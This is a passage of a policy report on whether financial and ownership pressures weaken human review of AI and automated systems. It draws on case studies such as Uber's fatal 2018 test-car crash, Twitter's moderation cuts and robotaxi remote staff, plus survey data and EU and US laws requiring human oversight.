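Uber's self-driving unit had to impress a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing it, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Employees were anxious about a test ride planned for April 2018, Business Insider reported. By March, the cars still could not meet a goal of averaging 13 miles between interventions by the person on board. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles between interventions the year before. In a later Business Insider investigation, insiders described pressure to make the ride smoother for a year-end demonstration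 by not letting the car respond to everything it detected.

The safety record comes from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Uber originally put two people in each test car, one in the driver's seat ready to take over and one noting unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to the driver after installing a tablet that made note-taking simpler. Uber told the investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The 254 operators at its centre in Tempe, Arizona, could cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Fortune (2018).

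On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going.
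- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator.
- **0.2 seconds:** The car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator took hold of the steering wheel.

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and eliminated a layer of safety. A second person might have seen the danger or reminded the driver to watch the road. But the second operator was officially only a note-taker, so a count of safety staff might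 not have shown the change.

But the crash had several other causes. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference, and tests suggest the system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Managers rarely watched the recordings from cameras inside the cars, although their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact.

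The link to Uber's investors is weaker still. Uber said its reason was to test faster, and the reported pressure came from managers and competitors. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that the self-driving unit was spending about $500 million a year and that Uber had brought in outside investors to share the cost, which helped to silence critics. Those investors joined in 2019, so this isn't evidence of what investors wanted in 2017. Like a start-up seeking new funding, a unit that earned no money had more reason to show progress than to save wages.

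Uber restored the second operator when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that alerted operators and supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The company paid for more review after the crash, while it still had the same kind of owners.

### Moderation after Elon Musk bought Twitter

Elon Musk and other investors bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, of which the company borrowed about $13 billion. This was a leveraged buyout, but unlike a private equity fund, Musk had no deadline for selling the company. A week later, he dismissed about half of the employees and said there was no choice because Twitter was losing over $4 million a day.

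In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand staffing figures from Twitter, now called X. The table shows worldwide figures from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

| Staff | Day before the purchase | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
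| Content moderators: employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators: contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Moderators are the closest to human reviewers in these figures because they check individual posts. Their number, including contractors, fell by 13%, compared with 80% for engineers. The hospital studies found a similar pattern, with lasting cuts among administrators but not clinicians. Losing so many engineers could still weaken moderation over time, because the detection software has to be kept up to date.

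X took longer to respond to users' reports of hateful conduct after the purchase. The median time rose from 10 to 12 hours for posts and from 16 to 28 hours for private messages. The delay mattered more for private messages because X did not use software to look for hateful conduct in them and relied entirely on user reports.

The moderators may also have had more work. Australian users made about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and 830,000 in the seven months after it, so the average number of reports per day rose by 23%. If reports rose as much in the rest of the world, each moderator had about 40% more reports to handle. X agreed with 0.86% of the Australian reports before the purchase and 0.75% after it. eSafety sees no significant difference between these rates, so there is little sign that a heavier workload led moderators to make very different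 decisions, though the rates do not show whether those decisions were correct.

eSafety also cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and detected an average of 6,204 antisemitic posts a week on the platform before the purchase and 12,762 after it. The staff cuts may have contributed, but Musk also changed the rules. X restored 6,103 banned accounts in Australia, including 194 that it had suspended for hateful conduct, and did not monitor them more closely than other accounts. It also began to label some hateful posts and show them to fewer people instead of removing them. An owner who wants less moderation would employ fewer moderators even without debt, so the figures do not distinguish the effects of Musk's policies from those of financial pressure.

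X supplied all the staffing figures, and eSafety ruled that X's response did not comply with the legal notice, although the company later provided some of the missing information. The case also has no comparison group. Other technology companies laid off many employees in the same months, and some may have cut moderation too.

X kept cutting moderators after the first wave of layoffs. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that, according to X's transparency reports, the company had shrunk its moderation team by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced the number of EU languages the team covered from 11 to seven. X may have had nobody who could check whether the software had classified posts correctly in the languages it dropped.

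### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, belonged to its founders and venture investors until it listed in New York in September 2025. Its valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, so it had a strong reason to become profitable before the listing. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

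In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, while the AI continued to handle most chats.

The agents had answered customers' questions themselves, so the company automated a task rather than its review. But a customer who can ask for a person has a way to get an AI's mistake corrected. Klarna restored some of this protection a few months before listing its shares, when an owner interested only in the sale price might have avoided the expense. Customers easily notice poor service, and a bad reputation could have put off buyers of the shares. That would fit Hart and colleagues' theory that cost-cutting is less dangerous where customers can judge quality.

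It is hard to tell how much the service deteriorated. When Klarna introduced the assistant, it reported that customers were as satisfied as before and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna was seeking investors' attention both when it made this report and when it later admitted the decline.

### Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat

Waymo, which belongs mainly to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (about 180 instead of 1,020) and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

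The company made these calculations itself, using crash reports that other researchers can check. To estimate how often human drivers crash, it adjusts police figures upwards because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was less data. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits these results to the driverless vehicles it covered, so they are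 not evidence about other companies' cars.

Both comparisons are with ordinary drivers, not with Waymo cars that carry a trained safety driver. A safety driver might have prevented some of the roughly 180 injury crashes. The evidence shows that Waymo's cars cause less harm than human drivers even without safety drivers, but not that safety drivers no longer helped.

Tesla, also a listed company, has moved faster. It began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board monitoring the car, and started removing these monitors on 22 January 2026. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In September the Cybercab began carrying passengers there. It has no steering wheel, so Tesla cannot simply add a safety driver if the software proves unreliable.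 Stanciuc reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026) that the federal road safety regulator was evaluating the car's introduction.

Tesla's driverless taxis have too short a safety record, with too few injuries, to show whether they are more dangerous than human drivers or as safe as Waymo's. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article, counts 24 crashes over nearly 2 million driverless miles to the end of September. Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet may also have been driving more. Injuries are a safer basis for comparison with human drivers, because companies must report even slight contact that causes damage, while many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Over this distance, Tesla would have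 had one or two injury crashes at Waymo's rate, and six or seven at the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin. The article mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital.

### Remote staff

Neither company has removed people entirely. Staff in offices help the cars when they get stuck. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes how this works at Tesla, Waymo and five other companies, based on their answers in early 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars still depend on people.

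Waymo's remote workers give advice, which the car can reject. Half of them work abroad and need a local driving licence, but not an American one. A message takes 250 milliseconds to travel between the car and a worker abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. Overseas staff are presumably cheaper, so a company may be able to spend less on review without employing fewer reviewers.

Remote workers can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice but did not.

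Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In most cases the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote worker driving.

These differences are hard to attribute to ownership, since listed companies own all three taxi businesses. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, supported by Google's advertising profits, and opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla started removing monitors only seven months after its first paid rides. Its high share price depends partly on hopes for its taxis, which gives its managers a reason to show quick progress. However, no available document shows shareholders asking Tesla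 to remove the monitors.

A taxi company could also weaken review by assigning more cars to each remote worker. Passengers would not notice until several cars needed help at once. To detect such a change, regulators would need to know the number of cars per worker, how often the cars ask for help and how long they wait for an answer.

### Job cuts at Axel Springer and Nielsen

*Private equity's AI strategy* (2026) describes two further cases involving private equity ownership. It comes from the Private Equity Stakeholder Project (PESP), an advocacy group critical of the industry.

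The private equity firm KKR invested in Axel Springer, the German publisher of the newspaper Bild, before the company announced hundreds of job cuts in 2023. The publisher told employees that it would part with people whose tasks AI or other automated processes could perform. In 2025 its news site Business Insider dismissed 21% of its staff while "going all-in on AI". The group shrank from 17,000 employees in 2021 to 10,000 now, but layoffs probably account for only part of the fall because it also split in two in 2025. Newspapers with other kinds of owners have also cut many jobs.

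Elliott Investment Management and Brookfield bought Nielsen, which measures television audiences, in 2022. Elliott had reportedly wanted the company to invest more in technology and rely less on people. In 2023 Nielsen announced it would cut about 9% of its workforce. One news outlet linked the layoffs to interest on roughly $10 billion of debt and put the savings at $200 million a year, but Nielsen called the figures "way off". The company has since introduced several AI tools. Its workforce has shrunk from about 15,000 to 13,000.

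Neither record shows how many of these people checked software output, or whether errors increased. An editor who approves AI-written articles and a reporter replaced by AI both count simply as lost jobs. If Nielsen's audience figures became less accurate, advertisers and broadcasters might eventually notice, since they use the figures to set prices.

### Which owners leave a record

None of the documented failures here happened at a company owned by a private equity fund. This is only weak evidence that fund ownership is safer, because fund-owned companies disclose less. Zillow's investors could sue over misleading statements because its shares were publicly traded, whereas Nielsen stopped filing annual reports with the SEC after its buyout. If a fund-owned company removed its reviewers, the public might not find out unless someone died or a regulator investigated.

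At Zillow and Uber, managers weakened human review to grow or test faster rather than to save on wages. Research that looks only for falling labour costs would miss both cases.

| Case | Owner | Documented pressure | Change in human review | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Stock-market investors | Missed purchase targets | Automatic add-ons to analysts' prices (alleged) | Large losses; business closed | Unpredictable house prices, labour and supply shortages |
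| Uber, 2017–2018 | Founders, venture investors and SoftBank | Rivals far ahead; new chief executive to impress | Two operators reduced to one | Pedestrian killed | Phone use, software design, Volvo braking switched off |
| Twitter, 2022–2023 | Musk and co-investors, with heavy debt | Daily losses | 13% fewer moderators, 80% fewer safety engineers | Slower responses to reports | Deliberate change of policy |
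| Klarna, 2024–2025 | Founders and venture investors, then listed | Need for profit before listing | AI replaced many agents; some human service restored | Chief executive acknowledged lower quality | No independent measure of quality |
| Tesla, 2026 | Stock-market investors | None documented | Monitors removed; remote staff can drive | 24 reported driverless crashes, too few miles to judge | More driving may explain the rise in crashes |
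| Waymo, to June 2026 | Mainly Alphabet, a listed company | None documented | Safety drivers removed; remote staff advise | Far fewer injuries than with human drivers | Safety drivers might have prevented even more |
| Axel Springer, 2023–2025 | KKR and other shareholders | Not clearly documented | None recorded; jobs cut with AI cited | Effect on errors unknown | Decline of newspapers, division of the company |
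| Nielsen, since 2022 | Elliott and Brookfield | Debt payments (figures disputed) | None recorded; jobs cut and AI adopted | Effect on errors unknown | Changes in how people watch television |

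## Surveys and usage data: which owners adopt AI, and what managers say about review

Unlike case records, surveys and spending records cover many companies where nothing went wrong. They include a fair amount of data on which owners adopt AI, but much less on how often people check its output.

### Adoption by type of owner

Companies with venture or private equity (PE) investors are more likely to pay for AI tools than other companies. Lagonsin (2026), in *Private equity-backed firms trail venture rivals on AI*, reports that 77.4% of venture-backed businesses had paid AI subscriptions, compared with 58.8% of PE-backed businesses and 40.8% of the rest. The figures come from payment records at Ramp, a corporate spending platform, which published them with the consultancy Accordion. Accordion sells to PE firms and their companies, so it stands to gain if funds believe their companies need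 help with AI.

Industry could explain much of this difference. Among PE-backed companies, 76% in technology, media and telecommunications had subscriptions, compared with 39% in retail and consumer goods. That gap is wider than the one between PE-backed companies and the rest. A subscription is also weak evidence of how a company uses AI, since a chatbot for one employee counts as much as software that decides claims.

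Accordion and Ramp also surveyed 400 PE investors and finance chiefs. Nearly all the investors (98%) had told finance chiefs to make AI a priority, but fewer than one in three finance chiefs had put it to meaningful use. PE owners evidently press for adoption, but the survey results don't indicate that they press for less review.

Figures for listed companies use a much stricter definition of adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that 11% of the largest American listed companies had AI deeply integrated into their business processes in 2025, and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services. These numbers come from annual reports, in which false statements are illegal. Because the definitions differ, comparing these numbers with the subscription figures would not show that listed companies are far behind.

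Hospitals offer a better comparison because they all answered the same questions. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) combines a 2024 survey of American hospitals with records of private equity purchases. It counts hospitals as adopters only if they had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their work. The percentages in the table are adjusted for differences in size, location and other characteristics.

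| | PE-owned | Other for-profit | Nonprofit and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that answered the AI questions | 70 of 224 | 105 of 417 | 2,115 of 3,664 |
| Any AI | 33.3% | 8.8% | 32.4% |
| Clinical AI, such as diagnostic tools | 34.5% | 7.0% | 31.0% |
| Operational AI, such as billing or staff scheduling | 3.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Reported regulatory or safety challenges with AI | 49.7% | 57.6% | 71.1% |

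PE-owned hospitals did not avoid AI, although hospitals typically spend $2.5–5 million on introducing it and wait 18 to 24 months before it pays off, which might deter impatient owners. They were also not ahead in operational AI, which is probably where a fund would start if it wanted to replace office staff.

But the lead over other for-profit hospitals is uncertain. The PE-owned hospitals that answered belonged to only 23 hospital systems, each of which may make one decision for all its hospitals. When Friebel and colleagues allowed for this and for regional differences, the lead was 19.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from −2.8 to 42.1. The lead also shrank to 9.4 points and was no longer statistically significant when they removed hospitals that funds had previously owned from the comparison group.

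PE-owned hospitals were less likely than nonprofit ones to report regulatory and safety challenges. They may have had fewer problems or looked less hard for them. Friebel and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from this difference, because hospitals chose whether to answer.

In other surveys, for-profit hospitals adopted less AI than government ones. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that they were 8.5 percentage points less likely to use machine learning in their health record systems. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, they reported about four fewer uses of AI out of a possible 16. Seeking profit therefore does not seem to be enough to make a hospital adopt AI quickly.

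### Radiology job advertisements

Radiology Business' *Thousands of radiologists now work for private equity* reports that about 12% of American radiologists worked for private equity-backed groups in 2023, up from 1% ten years earlier. Job advertisements may reveal little about how these groups combine radiologists with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 82.4% of the radiology listings that the company RadBoard analysed did not mention AI. Some employers may use AI but not think it worth advertising.

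PE-backed groups offered a salary plus a payment for output in 60% of their job listings, whereas only 1% of listings from academic centres offered payment for output. Among 145 listings that gave a rate per unit of work, PE-backed groups offered the least, at $35, and academic centres the most, at $60. A radiologist at the lower rate has to do 71% more work to earn the same output payment, and so has more reason to hurry when checking an AI's findings. Independent practices were the most likely to pay by output alone, so this incentive is not unique to PE-backed groups.

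### The Anthropic and OpenAI ventures

In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that would install their AI in other businesses, with private equity firms as investors and those firms' portfolio companies among the first customers.

Anthropic's partners in its AI joint venture are Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The venture started with $1.5 billion, including $150 million from Goldman Sachs and about $300 million from each of the other three founders, according to *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced in July that the venture would be called Ode and that its core was Fractional AI, an engineering firm acquired in May. *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by August Ode had about 160 AI experts and planned to serve many companies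 outside private equity.

The OpenAI Deployment Company raised more than $4 billion from a group led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI keeps majority control of the venture and says its investment and consulting partners back more than 2,000 businesses (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped.

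Accounts of this guarantee differ. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* reports that investors can leave after five years with a total gain of 17.5%, while The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports a gain of 17.5% a year. On a $100 million investment, the first version guarantees $117.5 million after five years and the second about $224 million. The second would put much more pressure on OpenAI to make the venture grow quickly.

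Both AI companies gain customers from faster adoption and were preparing to list on the stock market. The private equity firms can profit from both their stake in the venture and higher earnings at the companies they own. A fund that owns part of the venture may be less inclined to ask whether a company needs the software it installs. But the fund also owns the company, so it loses money if the software fails in a way that customers or buyers notice before the fund sells the company.

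Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Hellman & Friedman did not commit to human review in their announcements, though OpenAI promised to connect its models to customers' existing "controls". Contracts with individual customers may go further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* reports that Anthropic's venture is developing "templates" that it can copy from one company to another. The design of the first projects could therefore matter a great deal, because copying could spread a good or poor review process to hundreds of companies.

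In one early project, an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA, an investor in OpenAI's venture, build a credit-risk tool in which some AI agents review the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao in *全力推动企业部署AI*. The bank still needs people who can recognise the errors, because one answer in five is wrong.

### Investors' hopes and workers' fears

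Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, argues that companies cannot find enough skilled people to install AI, and that the Anthropic venture will provide those people. Mid-sized companies often lack this expertise. If the venture's engineers have seen the same mistakes at other companies, they may also design better human review of the AI than a company could on its own.

The advocacy group PESP expects the ventures to speed up layoffs. *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (PESP, 2026) counts 71 large American employers among the companies involved, with almost 2 million workers. PESP objects that the announcements do not discuss the effects on workers or customers, and says that funds already face pressure from investors and interest payments to raise profits quickly. The 2 million figure is the total workforce, not an estimate of the jobs that AI will replace, and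 research on earlier buyouts found that the effects on employment varied widely by industry.

Some investors buy service firms, such as bookkeepers or call centres, to automate the work. Suppose an investor pays $8 million for a bookkeeping firm, eight times its EBITDA of $1 million. AI then replaces $3 million of the firm's yearly wages. If the investor spends $500,000 a year on people to check the AI's work, EBITDA rises to $3.5 million and the firm sells for $28 million at the same multiple. Without these reviewers, it sells for $32 million, provided the buyer does not notice the difference.

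Excluding software costs, the investor can therefore pay for review and still more than triple its money, though it would earn more without review. No known study has measured how many reviewers such investors keep.

### What managers say about review

Managers say human review matters a great deal. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German companies in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August 2026. They sent the questionnaire to chief executives, and about one company in eight gave a usable reply.

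Each manager imagined needing more capacity for work that junior employees usually do. Half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the other half read about tasks that require judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

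Managers rated review 4.32 on average for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Those at companies that used more kinds of AI gave slightly higher ratings, so experience with AI does not seem to have convinced them that review is unnecessary. Rost and Stephany did not compare companies by ownership.

Managers did not have to give anything up to make these ratings. A manager can consider review very important and still give a reviewer only 30 seconds per case. It would be more informative to ask managers how many minutes of an employee's time they would pay for, or which other spending they would cut before review.

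Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would lead companies to hire more experienced employees, partly to supervise it. But 25% of the same managers expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, and 10% expected AI to increase it. Existing employees could do the review, but they would need time for it.

Among companies with falling revenue that expected further declines, 41% thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced staff, compared with 23% of companies with mixed or stable revenue. This fits the earlier evidence that companies short of cash spend less on safety, but companies that plan to hire fewer experienced staff do not necessarily plan to cut human review.

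### Code review after an order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recorded what happened to review at a mid-sized software company that pushed its employees to produce more with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month.

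| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of people who reviewed code at the company grew by half, but pull requests roughly tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved many more without comment. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

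For every 100 pull requests before the order, the company later had about 310. If the percentages in the table apply to these totals, people reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number of unreviewed pull requests rose from 11 to about 99. A researcher who counted only reviewers, or only completed reviews, would conclude that human review had expanded.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were not unusually likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But they had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain, and such problems may take longer to appear. The automated reviewers may also have caught most of what people would have caught.

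He and colleagues do not name the company or its owners, so the study cannot show whether investors prompted the order. It does show that an output target can weaken review even if the review budget is not cut. If the PE investors who tell finance chiefs to prioritise AI also set output targets, review at their companies may weaken in the same way.

Other evidence suggests that this company is not unique. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers indicated that the growing number of code changes may push teams towards AI review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting by contributor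 rather than by change removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many coding agents at once, the rate of human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### The missing study of ownership and review

No known study compares human review of AI under different owners. Friebel and colleagues describe theirs as the first to link PE ownership of hospitals to the use of AI, and it does not cover review. To measure the effect of ownership, researchers would need four kinds of data from before and after a purchase, and from similar companies that kept their owners:

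- the date of the purchase, the company's debt and the time left before the owner must sell
- the number of automated decisions and the share that a person checked in time to change them
- the minutes that reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the system
- the share of errors that they caught, including planted ones

Hospitals already report similar information. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* combines data on whether each hospital is for-profit, nonprofit or public with a survey that asks whether hospitals test their predictive AI for accuracy and bias and monitor it after introduction. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals that used machine learning monitored it in this way, though testing a model is different from checking its individual decisions. Researchers could add the private equity purchase records that Friebel and colleagues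 used to these data.

In Friebel's sample, only 22 PE-owned hospitals and nine other for-profit hospitals had fully adopted AI, which is too few to compare their monitoring rates reliably. If about 58% of each group monitored its AI, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 38 percentage points.

Software companies may be the better place to start because their systems automatically record who reviewed each change, when, and whether the reviewer commented. He and colleagues compared developers before and after each began to use AI. Researchers could use the same method to compare companies before and after a fund bought each one, if enough of those companies agreed to share their records.

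## Laws that require a human reviewer

A law that requires human review applies to a company that deploys AI, whoever its owner is. If the law works, a fund that plans to sell the company in a year must maintain the same standard of review as a family that never sells. But if the law only requires a person to be present, the company can comply with nominal review. A stricter law might specify the time per case, the number of reviewers, their qualifications, their authority to overrule the system, or the records the company must keep.

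### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human review of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reverse its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

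Neither article sets a minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A provider could put a minimum time in its instructions, but that would make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's. The act requires a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

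The duties cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Rent-setting and ordinary content moderation are not on the list, and driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules. A company cannot avoid the duties by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". But a provider may decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a person's assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system more influence than its provider intended.

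None of these duties applied in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A fund that bought a recruitment company in 2021 and sells it in mid-2027 will have sold it before the rules take effect. The next owner can avoid them for as long as the company keeps its old software.

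National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Article 99 sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and some mid-sized companies. Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 million saves €1 million a year by dismissing reviewers. If it risks a €15 million fine, the expected fine exceeds the saving once the yearly chance of punishment is above about 7%. If it qualifies for the lower maximum of €3 million, the threshold is about 33%.

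Authorities may find it hard to prove a breach. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision seldom shows automation bias, and that people often disagree about the right decision. They suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of reviewers' decisions. They also criticise the act for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias when deployers control the workload that contributes to it. In their view, Article 26 implies a similar duty for deployers, though it does not mention the bias. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

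Technical standards may add detail. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, is a draft European standard on human oversight, with clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. DIN accepted comments on it until October 2026. The European Commission also promises later guidance on deployers' duties in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

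### The right to avoid a fully automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene. Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and people can also sue.

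Because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, it gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Dutch courts considered this problem when drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 a district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

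The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2023. Turner (2023) reports that the court considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that Uber had described manual investigations by a team in Kraków but had not shown that they were more than symbolic. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Article 22 does not require companies to record how often reviewers disagree with the software, but this ruling gives them good reason to do so.

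The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber deactivated drivers without meaningful human intervention, VinciWorks reports. Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines whether a lender grants a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

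The Commission has proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change in their draft compromise. Negotiations on the GDPR amendments were still under way in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

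### American rules on insurance denials

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software and penalise insurers, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

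A doctor who signs a denial after 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna, would presumably break SB 1120, since nobody can consider a patient's history that quickly. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or require insurers to report how long reviews take, so regulators would have to investigate. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires medical directors to exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This directly addresses automation bias, though regulators will have trouble proving what a director relied on.

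State laws of this kind generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to health plans that employers fund themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces federal rules for Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. CMS has explained that an algorithm may assist, but its prediction alone cannot justify ending a nursing stay. CMS can fine insurers, stop them from enrolling new members or end their contracts. It proposed more explicit rules on AI in late 2024 but did not adopt them the following spring.

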